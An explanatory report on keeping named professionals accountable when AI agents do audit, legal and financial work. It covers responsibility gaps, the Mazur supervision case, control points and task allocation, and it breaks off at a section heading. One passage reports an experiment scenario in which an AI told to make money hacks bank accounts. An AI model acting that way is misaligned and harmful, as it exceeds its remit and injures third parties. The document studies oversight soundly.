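# Keeping people accountable for professional work done by AI agents

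## What accountability and assurance mean, and what AI agents change

Auditors, lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial advisers answer personally for their work. If a bridge design, a diagnosis or a set of audited accounts is wrong, a named person has to explain what they did and why, and may lose money or the right to practise. Firms in several of these professions now give part of the work to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools and making some choices on their own. The person who signs off the result may never have seen most of the work behind it. Whether their signature still provides any assurance depends on what they could control and know, and on what the firm can show about it.

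### How a profession makes its members answerable

Doctors, lawyers and engineers typically belong to statutory professions, whose members work under rules backed by legislation. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) describes how these professions usually regulate their members. Applicants register with a professional body, which sets standards for members and may discipline them. The body checks applicants' education on entry and often keeps checking afterwards. Successful applicants get a licence, and in many professions it allows them to do reserved work, which only licensed or authorised people may lawfully do.

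Reserving a professional title is a weaker control than restricting who may do the work. Every Canadian province and territory restricts who may use the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work in its own way. Engineers Canada, the regulators' umbrella body, has found the work difficult to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

The licence also lets the professional body discipline its members. Those who break its code of conduct face proceedings that can end, usually before a judge, in removal from the register. An injured client can also sue for negligence. NiFhaolain and colleagues call this a twin-track approach. Discipline protects the public from a repeat, while damages put the client back where they were. On either track, professionals must justify their decisions to experts in their field, who are harder to satisfy than laypeople.

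Professional indemnity insurance covers damages, so compensation does not depend entirely on the professional's own savings. It is mandatory for only 69 of the 229 regulated professions that NiFhaolain and colleagues counted in Ireland.

Although firms have more money than individuals, NiFhaolain and colleagues argue that pursuing only firms leaves nobody with a personal reason to prevent harm, because incorporation exists largely to limit personal liability. Professional duties also outrank an employer's instructions, at least formally. For example, a solicitor employed by a company in England and Wales must put the wider public interest ahead of the company's wishes when they conflict. An AI agent has no licence or money to lose, so all these sanctions have to fall on a person or a firm.

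### Accountability, responsibility, liability and assurance in one audit opinion

Suppose a partner in a British audit firm signs an opinion that a company's accounts give a true and fair view, and the accounts turn out to include a large fictitious sale.

*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or firm to explain the work, justify it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The partner takes on that duty when signing, even if junior staff did all the testing. The partner is the *responsible person*, the named professional who answers for a piece of work, whoever or whatever produced it.

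*Responsibility* in the moral sense is about whether it is fair to blame someone. The partner probably deserves blame for missing the sale if they never opened the file. If the client's managers forged documents well enough to pass a competent test, perhaps nobody at the audit firm does. Appointing someone as the responsible person does not settle whether they deserve blame, and much of the difficulty with agents comes from assuming that it does.

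*Liability* is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it can fall on someone who had no control over it. The firm may have to pay for the carelessness of an employee the partner never met. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, the partner signs in their own name on the firm's behalf, which identifies them as the person who must answer for the work but gives them no extra civil liability.

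*Assurance* is evidence-based confidence that a claim is true, given to someone who relies on that claim. Here, that person is the reader of the opinion. A bank that lent money relying on the accounts had assurance, but its confidence was misplaced. Suing the firm may get the bank its money back, but a firm that settles every claim without explaining anything has avoided accountability, even though it has met its liability.

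### Assurance as a relation between three parties

In an audit, a company's directors make a claim in the form of accounts, and an independent auditor examines it against agreed criteria, the accounting standards. Shareholders and lenders rely on the auditor's conclusion because they would otherwise have only the directors' word. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), notes in the institute's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that dictionaries link the word "assurance" to both promise and confidence. A signature without supporting evidence is assurance only in the sense of a promise.

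Auditors offer two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the accounts give a true and fair view. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and accepts a higher risk. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. An annual audit gives reasonable assurance, and a review of half-year results normally gives limited assurance.

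People have started to apply the word "assurance" to AI, but Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told the same ICAEW conference that AI assurance has no fixed definition. His working definition is an evidence-based process of evaluating a system against declared objectives and legal, technical and ethical requirements.

The meaning of "human assurance" is even less settled, but it could be defined in terms of the three parties. A firm claims that identified people are in a position to answer for what its agents did. Someone other than those people examines the evidence. Clients, regulators and the public rely on the result. Human assurance is their evidence-based confidence that the firm's claim is true. A *human assurance requirement* is a rule on what a firm must show about the people who answer for its agents' work.

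A partner who signs four hundred agent-written files without reading them is accountable and may be insured, but the definition rightly excludes this arrangement because nobody has evidence that the partner could answer for the contents. A firm whose agent has a measured error rate of one in a thousand may have excellent AI assurance, but it has no human assurance if nobody there can explain any particular result. The definition is harder to apply to a sole practitioner, who makes the claim and has no colleague to examine it. An inspector or professional body would have to examine it, or the client would again be relying on the practitioner's promise.

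### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, defines an agentic system as one that can pursue a goal across multiple steps "without step-by-step human instruction".

An auditor might use a chatbot to check that the purchases in a company's ledger really happened. For each purchase, the auditor pastes in the invoice and the matching ledger entry, asks whether they agree, reads the answer and decides what to do next. Checking sixty invoices this way is tedious, but the auditor sees all sixty answers.

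With an agent, the auditor sets the goal once. The agent then pulls the ledger from the client's accounting system, picks a sample, fetches the invoices and compares amounts and dates. Three invoices are missing, so it emails the client's staff and assesses their replies. It then drafts the working paper. The auditor opens a finished document listing fifty-eight matches and two exceptions. If the agent misread a date or accepted a weak explanation for a missing invoice, the evidence is somewhere in a log of several hundred operations, assuming the firm kept one.

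Some of those steps also had effects outside the conversation. The client's staff received emails that no auditor wrote. A person has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it has any such effect, but an agent may already have acted on its own error.

Designers can bring a person back into the work at *control points*, set moments when an agent must stop for a person to review, authorise or redirect it. Nobody has to watch the agent between control points.

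### How widely the professions use agents

The clearest figure on the use of AI agents comes from Thomson Reuters, which has a commercial interest because it sells research and AI software to lawyers and accountants. It surveyed more than 1,500 organisations for a report published in early 2026. Only 15% already used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to, according to Furman in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*. Generative AI of any kind was much more common, with 40% of organisations using it, up from 22% a year before, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). The respondents were law firms, tax firms, governments and corporate legal, risk and tax departments, so the figures don't cover doctors or engineers. They are also most of a year old, and the share using agents is probably higher by now.

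Chartered Accountants Worldwide, an international accountancy body, and the pollster Ipsos found that 83% of the working chartered accountants they surveyed used AI at least weekly and 41% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (24 November 2026). Fewer than half of respondents had received AI training through their organisations. The usage figures cover AI in general, and a single question to a chatbot counts as use in such a survey, so they do not show how many accountants use agents.

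A firm cannot supervise agent work that it does not know about. In June 2026, 34% of professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, in ways it could not see, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). The share was 41% among those who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI.

ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, concluded that an organisation deploying an AI agent remains legally responsible for complying with existing rules. The regulators also described a "many hands problem", in which accountability for a failure may be split between whoever built the model, whoever built the system around it and whoever deployed it. Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive,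 said the practical difficulty is that agents "operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed".

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually think it is fair to hold someone responsible only if two conditions are met. The person must have had control, meaning they could have chosen to act differently, and they must have known what they were doing and what might come of it.

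Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) used these conditions to explain how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. In his account, an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user because it specifies how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an implicit manual. You are at fault if you burn your house down with one, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to do that.

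Agents weaken both conditions. In the purchases task, the auditor gave up control over which excuses to accept and no longer knew that there had been any. Losing knowledge also reduces control, because a person cannot stop a step they do not know about. Even at a control point, the auditor may accept the agent's work without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Matthias wrote that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. He was writing about programmers, but the same applies to the auditor.

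Matthias considers a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the accident. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the vehicle acted on facts it gathered after landing. Matthias argues that neither person had enough control to be fairly blamed. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, a class of harms for which nobody can fairly answer. An AI agent can create the same difficulty even if it doesn't learn while it operates, because an open-ended goal and unfamiliar documents already make its steps hard to predict.

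Matthias dismissed the remedy of having an expert check the machine's work. If every machine could have a controlling human expert, he wrote in a footnote, nobody would need the machine. That seems too quick, because checking can take much less time than doing the work. A firm could supervise an agent and still save money, provided that the quick check finds the errors. Matthias also rejected relying on a high success rate, because it doesn't rule out a particular error. But professional accountability has never required certainty, and auditors accept a known risk every time they test a sample.

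In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener gives a more basic reply, arguing that the problem is a surplus of responsible people. Kiener treats responsibility as answerability, a duty to give one's reasons. People are answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, by bad luck, runs over a child. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care. When a self-driving vehicle crashes, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all owe an answer in the same way.

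When so many people are answerable, nobody can question them all, and picking out a few looks arbitrary. Kiener suggests that a person can resolve this by *taking* responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without injustice. Kiener's examples mostly involve vehicles, but a professional signature looks very much like such an act. The professional signs knowingly, in return for the right to do reserved work.

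The reply preserves only part of accountability. Someone without control can still explain and justify what was done, but striking them off for an error they could neither foresee nor prevent would still be unfair. Kiener leaves blame open until an investigation finds fault. A firm that wants its responsible person to bear consequences fairly has to give that person real control and knowledge beforehand.

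### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody could fairly take the blame, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a person took too much of it. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had limited control over fails. That person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

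One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining. The control room had no direct indicators of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

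Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed over to pilots who were used mostly to monitoring it. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which left the pilot as the only thing that could malfunction. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Elish comments that control has spread out but responsibility "has not scaled accordingly". A rule that makes a partner answerable for an agent's work, without giving them time or information to check it, would put them in much the same position as the pilot.

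Elish is careful about how widely she applies the idea. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. Because she picked accidents that illustrate the pattern, they cannot show how common it is.

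Recent experiments suggest that it is far from automatic. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to read about a user who told an AI to make money, after which the AI hacked bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the choices:

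| Who chose the hacking | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | 87 | 47 |
| The user set the goal, the AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both goal and means | 49 | 73 |

When a later experiment added the developer to the story, people gave the user a smaller causal role but did not reduce the AI's. So onlookers do not simply blame the nearest human, at least when they are told plainly who decided what, which is often in dispute after a real accident.

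The user in these stories was also an ordinary person with no duty to supervise. A professional does have that duty, which may change the result. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people assigned blame when a norm was broken, whether by a human or a machine. A partner who signs an agent's work unread has broken a professional norm and can expect the blame, but one who read the file carefully and found no sign of the fault has a much better claim to be spared.

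## Name the person who answers for the work

Professionals have always had help, such as clerks who draft documents for solicitors and trainees who test samples for audit partners. The law therefore already has rules on what the person in charge must do when others do most of the work. The fullest recent account of these rules comes from an English dispute over an unpaid legal bill. For six months, the case seemed to make ordinary practice in many law firms a crime.

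### The Mazur case

The dispute in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (Court of Appeal, 2026) began when a law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys, tried to recover more than £50,000 in fees from two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. It hired a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue them. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' "Head of Commercial Litigation", drafted the claim form, submitted it through the courts' online system and signed the particulars of claim. He had no right to practise as a solicitor because he had been suspended in 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under the supervision of a solicitor, Robert Ashall. Ashall spoke to him regularly about individual cases and met him every month.

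Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, noticed that Middleton had no practising certificate. Conducting litigation is reserved work under the Legal Services Act 2007, and anyone who does it without being entitled to can go to prison for up to two years. A county court judge let the claim go ahead, partly because the SRA had written that the staff of an authorised firm could do such work. The SRA took the opposite position when the High Court asked for its view.

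In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that an unauthorised person could support a solicitor in conducting litigation, but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. He did not decide which of the two Middleton had done. Law centres, which are charities where one solicitor may supervise five caseworkers, had to reorganise at short notice. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives regulates about 17,500 lawyers, most of whom are not themselves authorised to conduct litigation. It joined the case to appeal.

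The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss held that the "conduct of litigation" in the Act means tasks such as issuing a claim or serving a document, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. So when a clerk issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, it is the solicitor who carries on the litigation. Lady Justice Andrews added that the question in each case is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual".

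An exchange during the hearing helps explain this reading. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor had to approve the documents in every case before anyone could start it. The SRA then proposed an exception for simple debt claims, in which staff followed detailed flow charts and might issue a claim that no solicitor knew about. The Institute replied that this exception conceded the argument, because issuing such a claim would be an offence unless the solicitor had stayed responsible for it without seeing it.

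Legal history supported the same conclusion. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time had left a case to his clerk. The House of Lords made him pay costs for the misconduct that followed, but treated delegation itself as inevitable. Birss saw no sign that Parliament had meant to end delegation in 2007.

Delegation still requires what the Court of Appeal called "proper direction, management supervision and control". Some tasks need a solicitor's approval beforehand. For routine ones, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough. The Institute accepted that a solicitor could remain responsible during a week's holiday but not during a year's sabbatical. The judges left the details to regulators.

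They also revised their wording after publication. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) quotes the original text, which made a clerk's work lawful "provided" the solicitor had made appropriate arrangements for supervision, and warns practitioners that poor supervision could lead to jail. In the revised text, those arrangements are "a matter of regulation", so weak supervision now seems to be mainly grounds for discipline. But if there were no supervision at all, it would be hard to argue that the clerk was acting for the solicitor.

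### Whether the ruling reaches software

The judges wrote only about people, and the computer systems they mentioned were for filing claims. The offence applies only to "a person", which in English law can include a company but not software, so nobody can prosecute an AI agent for conducting litigation. The court had no reason to consider whether a solicitor may delegate to one.

A later court could treat an agent as a tool, like a word processor, and regard whatever the agent did as the solicitor's own act. Or it could treat the agent as something like a clerk and ask whether the solicitor directed and controlled it. The choice matters a great deal if the agent decides what to file, files it and tells the solicitor afterwards, but hardly matters if the agent only fills in a form and waits.

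The court's reading of "carry on" seems to favour asking who had control in both cases. A solicitor who directed nothing is not obviously carrying on the litigation, whatever performed the tasks. But if the solicitor isn't carrying it on and the software can't, reserved work is being done with no professional in charge and perhaps with no one committing an offence. No court has yet ruled on this.

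Before the appeal, the Law Society advised that the use of AI for key decisions in litigation "remains unresolved", according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. The appeal did not resolve it. Writing in the Law Gazette afterwards, Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, pointed out that the Act does not define when an AI system stops being a tool and starts to determine the litigation. If the system picks the next step and triggers the filing while a lawyer glances at the result, he argues, the lawyer may be acting as a fuse, a component designed to absorb failure. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a solicitor has agreed to take on that role.

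In June 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published new guidance, *Effective supervision*, which covers AI in two short paragraphs. AI output must have appropriate human review, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service delivered with AI. None of the guidance's six case studies involves AI.

### Garfield.AI

Garfield.AI is a law firm that provides its whole service through an AI litigation assistant. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and the SRA authorised it as the first firm of its kind. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported that its founder, Philip Young, was not worried after the High Court ruling. He said that his software cannot conduct litigation because it is not a person, and that a qualified solicitor, at that time Young himself, checked every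 document before it went out.

Young's checking matters much more than his point about personhood, because it identifies someone who can stop each document, while nobody would bring a charge against the software anyway. He said he would hire more solicitors if the firm produced more documents than he could read. He may not need to for a while, because he estimates that 70% to 80% of letters before action lead to payment or another resolution without a court claim, and writing these letters is not reserved work. Checking took longest when a debtor defended the claim, which happens in about 2% to 5% of cases.

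A television programme gave Garfield and a trainee solicitor the same job, preparing a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took under ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which papers were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have had to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. One comparison is weak evidence of overall quality, but it suggests a limit to checking finished documents, because a solicitor who reads only the draft may not notice a fact that the client supplied and the software left out.

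Garfield won its first trial in 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, the case depended on an oral agreement, and a human barrister, Dominic Li, presented it and called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise". The win shows that the firm's preparation was good enough for one hard-fought case, but not how much of that was due to the software rather than the people who checked its work.

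Young read everything, which was more than the Court of Appeal later required for routine work by clerks. Whether he could now read only a sample depends on how similar an agent is to a clerk.

### An agent compared with an unqualified employee

The SRA says supervision should always include some direct discussion with the person doing the work. A solicitor who asks a clerk why a claim leaves out an invoice hears what the clerk remembers, and may notice the clerk hesitate. An agent will also answer, usually fluently, but it composes the answer when asked. That answer may not describe what caused the omission, so a log of what the agent opened and sent is better evidence.

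Solicitors can check experienced clerks less because a clerk's past work is a fair guide to the next file. An agent can build up a record too, probably a much larger one, but that record belongs to a particular model with particular instructions, and the supplier may replace the model next month. A clerk who understands a correction will also usually apply it to similar cases. With an agent, the firm has to write the correction into the agent's instructions and test whether it works, though once it does, it should work on every file.

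Faults spread in the same way. In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, six paralegals advise clients on leases using a template. The developer changes its standard terms and nobody updates the template. The paralegals don't realise that they should read the leases too, and the supervising partner never samples their work, so the firm gives wrong advice for more than five years. An agent could give the same wrong advice in thousands of files in a week. A fault in every file is easy to find, and the partner could have found this one by comparing one letter with one lease. But sampling can miss rarer faults. If an agent makes a serious error in one file out of 200, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

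The biggest difference between a clerk and an agent is probably that the clerk can be disciplined. An unauthorised clerk who takes over a case may commit a crime and can lose their job, so they have personal reasons to stay within instructions and ask when unsure. The SRA says it will consider action against unauthorised people who set strategy or deal with the court as if the case were theirs. These penalties don't deter software, so when an agent does the work, only the supervisor has something to lose. The firm has to replace the clerk's caution with control points and limits on what the agent can do.

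The comparison is unfair to software in one respect, because the flow charts in the SRA's argument describe conventional automation better than they describe people. Another of the SRA's fictional firms gives 12 paralegals a process map for consumer claims, and some of them follow it while ignoring what defendants have told them. An ordinary program follows a flow chart every time, and the firm can test every branch. But an agent may choose its own steps, and *Mazur* is weak authority for sampling such an agent's work as if it were a trusted clerk's. It is safer to start with the supervision a new and inexperienced clerk would need, and to relax it only as evidence about that agent accumulates.

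### Comparable duties in other professions

Audit rules require the named person to stay involved throughout the work. Under ISA (UK) 220, the standard on quality in individual audits, the engagement partner must be involved enough to determine whether the audit's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. The partner can assign procedures to others but must direct, supervise and review them. Before dating the report, the partner must also determine that this involvement was sufficient. ISQM (UK) 1, which covers the whole firm, makes the firm's chief executive or managing partner ultimately accountable for the system of quality management, including technology. That person therefore answers for the conditions in which the firm uses an agent, while the engagement partner answers for relying on it in a particular audit.

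American engineers have a stricter concept, *responsible charge*. The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets it as active engagement from conception to completion, and says that reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not enough. Under that interpretation, an engineer who receives a finished design from an agent could not properly seal it, however carefully they checked it.

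The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people in 1981, shows why the profession is strict. A change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans, argued that he should not answer for work he had left to the project engineer. A Missouri appeal court disagreed in 1988 and upheld the loss of both men's licences.

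Doctors in Britain can pass on more of the responsibility when they delegate. The General Medical Council holds them accountable for the decision to delegate care to a colleague and for the steps they take to keep the patient safe, but not for what the colleague then does. This works because the colleague is often a registered professional too. If a doctor could delegate to an agent on the same terms, nobody would answer for what it did. In many American states, a supervising physician answers more fully for a physician assistant's care, and some states limit how many people a physician can supervise or delegate to. Texas, for example, generally lets a doctor delegate prescribing to no more than seven nurses and physician assistants.

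The American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover lawyers' supervision of other lawyers and of nonlawyers. Managers must make reasonable efforts to have suitable measures in place to prevent breaches of professional duty. Supervisors also answer for a breach if they ordered it, ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A lawyer who never looks at an agent's work will seldom learn of a breach in time, so holding that lawyer accountable depends mainly on the duty to have measures in place.

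The Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applied these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, firms need policies and training, and lawyers may not rely solely on AI for tasks that call for professional judgement. But a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a small set of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily read every contract afterwards. That advice fits an agent that sends emails itself less well than a tool that produces text for a lawyer to read.

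Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, British financial firms must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent it. Senior managers must also delegate only to an "appropriate person" and oversee the result. It is unclear how software could qualify as an appropriate person.

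### What the named person needs

These duties differ in strictness, but to perform any of them, a person needs information, time, competence, a defined scope and the authority to stop the agent.

The SRA illustrates scope with a fictional injury practice in which one solicitor directly supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The staff may draft letters to medical experts and summarise the reports that come back, but only the solicitor decides whether a report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. A firm using an agent could set the agent's permissions the same way, so that it can summarise a report but cannot send a letter that relies on it.

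The person who answers for the work needs to see things that nobody thought to raise. The SRA wants supervisors' samples to include work that the supervisee did not ask them to look at. For an agent, this means including doubts it settled by itself, such as when it accepted a weak excuse for a missing invoice and did not report an exception to the auditor. The agent's own summary is a poor place to look for these doubts.

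Whether a supervisor has enough time is easier to judge. The SRA says it would not be effective for a solicitor with a full caseload to supervise ten paralegals by looking at their work every few months. An agent can easily produce more work than ten paralegals.

The named person has to know the field well enough to recognise unacceptable work, and know how the agent tends to fail. They do not have to be better than the agent at every task. The SRA accepts that a solicitor three years into practice can supervise a colleague with twenty years' experience, given suitable controls. But in the consumer claims example, the supervisor of the 12 paralegals has four years' experience, all in criminal litigation. That is the wrong competence, and the firm pays a £30,000 fine.

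Authority to stop the work hardly comes up in the guidance, because any solicitor can tell a clerk to stop working on a file. But an agent may run on a system that only the IT department or the supplier can switch off. The responsible person needs to be able to halt the agent immediately, on their own judgement, and find out what it has already sent. They don't have that authority if they need permission from the head of a business unit whose targets depend on the agent.

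### How naming fails

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime. AI agents make the same evasion easy, since one person approves the tool, another configures it, a third runs it and a fourth signs the result. Each may owe an explanation, as Kiener argues, but a client needs to know whom to ask first. Several people can have separate duties as long as one of them answers for each finished piece of work.

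The dispute in *Mazur* arose largely from confusion over who was responsible for the case. The court papers presented Middleton as head of litigation. Ashall told the court in August 2024 that he was conducting the case, but a judge had already stayed it. The Court of Appeal thought that after this statement there could be no doubt about who was responsible, and found it hard to see why the dispute had gone on so long. If the file had named Ashall from the start, two years of litigation might have been unnecessary.

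A firm can also name someone who has no power. Suppose it tells a junior lawyer to approve two hundred agent drafts a day and treats every rejection as a delay. The lawyer is easy to identify but cannot control the work. The SRA expects solicitors to judge whether they can exercise proper control in practice before they act as supervisors, which implies that they should sometimes refuse the role. Junior staff will find that difficult, so a more useful sign of control is whether the named person has ever stopped the agent or sent work back, and what happened to them when they did.

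Sometimes a person with a senior title and a clear area of responsibility still depends on a supplier for the facts they need. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. A sister company, SABIS, had built the system with the help of dozens of subcontractors. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, relied on SABIS's confirmation that it was ready without making sure that the bank had enough evidence to support this. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps.

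A partner whose firm buys an agent is in a similar position, because the supplier knows how it built the model and when it will change it. The SRA requires an authorised individual to stay responsible for AI-assisted services, which seems to prevent the firm from treating the agent's work as outsourced. The SRA says that a firm which outsources work entirely, for instance to a foreign lawyer, is not responsible for supervising it in the ordinary sense. The partner therefore needs a contract that gives access to test results and logs and requires notice of changes, or a good reason to trust the agent without them.

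### Whether "reasonable steps" needs a clearer definition

Senior managers and supervising lawyers must both do what is reasonable, but they may find out what that was only after something has gone wrong. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Datoo wants the SRA to give practical examples of how much review AI work needs, when a lawyer must sign it off and what records to keep.

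*Mazur* supports their case. The SRA reversed its position on Middleton's work and then lost on appeal. If the regulator could not reliably say what the rules required of one supervised employee, a solicitor can hardly be confident about what they require when an agent does the work. Vague duties may also lead cautious people to produce paperwork that protects them without improving the work.

On the other side, supervision depends so much on circumstances that any fixed rule would be wrong for many firms. A rule that supervisors must read 10% of an agent's output would require too much checking for reminder letters and far too little for deportation cases. Firms would also tend to treat the figure as all they had to do, even after the agent changed. Longer guidance doesn't remove the doubt either. The SRA's guidance grew from nine pages to 24 after the appeal, according to Legal Futures'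 *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, and the Law Society's vice-president still thought the judgment left some areas "a little uncertain".

Worked examples seem better than either a formula or no guidance. The SRA's example of ten neglected paralegals is more useful to a solicitor than a page of principles, and it doesn't fix a ratio for everybody. A regulator could publish a similar example in which an agent issues debt claims and a solicitor reads one in twenty, and say whether that is enough. Until one does, managers can protect themselves by writing down, before the agent starts, why they think their controls are adequate. The SRA already expects solicitors to record such reasons. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people exercise responsibility for the key formal steps and strategic decisions.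 An investigator could then judge the manager's reasoning by what the manager knew at the time, which is fairer than judging it in hindsight after a failure.

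## Decide which work an agent may do

After naming a responsible person, a firm still has to decide how much an agent may do before that person steps in. Suppose an accounting firm in England, which also has legal and financial planning teams, buys an agent that can summarise client meetings, draft tax returns, file debt claims in court and recommend pension transfers. Even if the agent does all four well, the firm should not give it the same freedom in each.

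### Four questions about each task

The firm should first split each job into separate acts, because drafting a tax return and submitting it carry different risks. It can then ask four questions about each act:

1. Does the law reserve it to a person?
2. How bad would a serious but plausible error be?
3. Could anyone undo the error, and until when?
4. Could a reviewer see the error in the work the agent hands over?

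A person has to make any decision that the law reserves for people, however good the agent is. For other decisions, the agent can act first if an error would do little harm or someone could easily undo it, and a person can check a sample of its work afterwards. If an error would be serious and permanent, a person must step in before the agent acts. Approving the finished work is enough only if the reviewer could spot the error. Otherwise, the reviewer has to make the judgment and use the agent only for preparation.

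In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects firms to take a similar approach, automating more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse. He wants stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. The question about visibility is an addition to his criteria and changes the result for some tasks.

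| Task | Reserved by law? | Serious error | Can anyone undo it? | Could a reviewer see it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a client meeting | No | Leaves out something important | Yes, until someone relies on it | Only if they attended or check the recording | Write a draft for someone who attended to correct |
| Draft a tax return | No | Omits income | Yes, before submission | Only against the client's records | Prepare the return for an adviser to check and submit |
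| File a debt claim | Yes | Gives the debtor's old address | Partly, through the court | Only against other evidence | Prepare the claim for a solicitor to check and file |
| Recommend a pension transfer | Partly | Client gives up a guaranteed income | Almost never | Often not for years | Collect the facts and run projections |

The firm also has to ask how each piece of work will be used later. The meeting summary looks like the safest of these tasks, but the agent might leave out a client's statement that her husband is ill and she needs a secure income. If the planner later relies on the summary to write pension advice, the omission affects a decision that nobody can reverse.

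British law does not restrict the preparation of tax returns to a licensed profession, and an error in a draft does little harm if an adviser catches it. A taxpayer can normally amend a submitted self-assessment return for a year after the filing deadline, but may owe interest and a penalty by then. The adviser should therefore check the return just before it is submitted. This check requires the client's records, because a return that omits a rental property still looks complete.

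Filing a claim is reserved work. No court has extended the delegation allowed in *Mazur* to software, so it is safer for a solicitor to approve every claim. If the agent uses an out-of-date address, the debtor may never see the claim, and may then lose by default and have a judgment on their record for six years. They can ask the court to set the judgment aside only once they find out about it.

The pension transfer is the hardest case. A client who leaves a defined-benefit scheme gives up a guaranteed income for life, and the scheme rarely has to take them back. Under FCA rules, a qualified pension transfer specialist must give or check the advice, which appears to let an agent write the recommendation and a specialist check it. But whether a transfer is wise depends on the client's health, spending and attitude to risk, and a specialist reading a fluent recommendation could easily miss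 a reason against transferring. The specialist should reach a view before reading any of the agent's conclusions.

### The Mills Review's five roles

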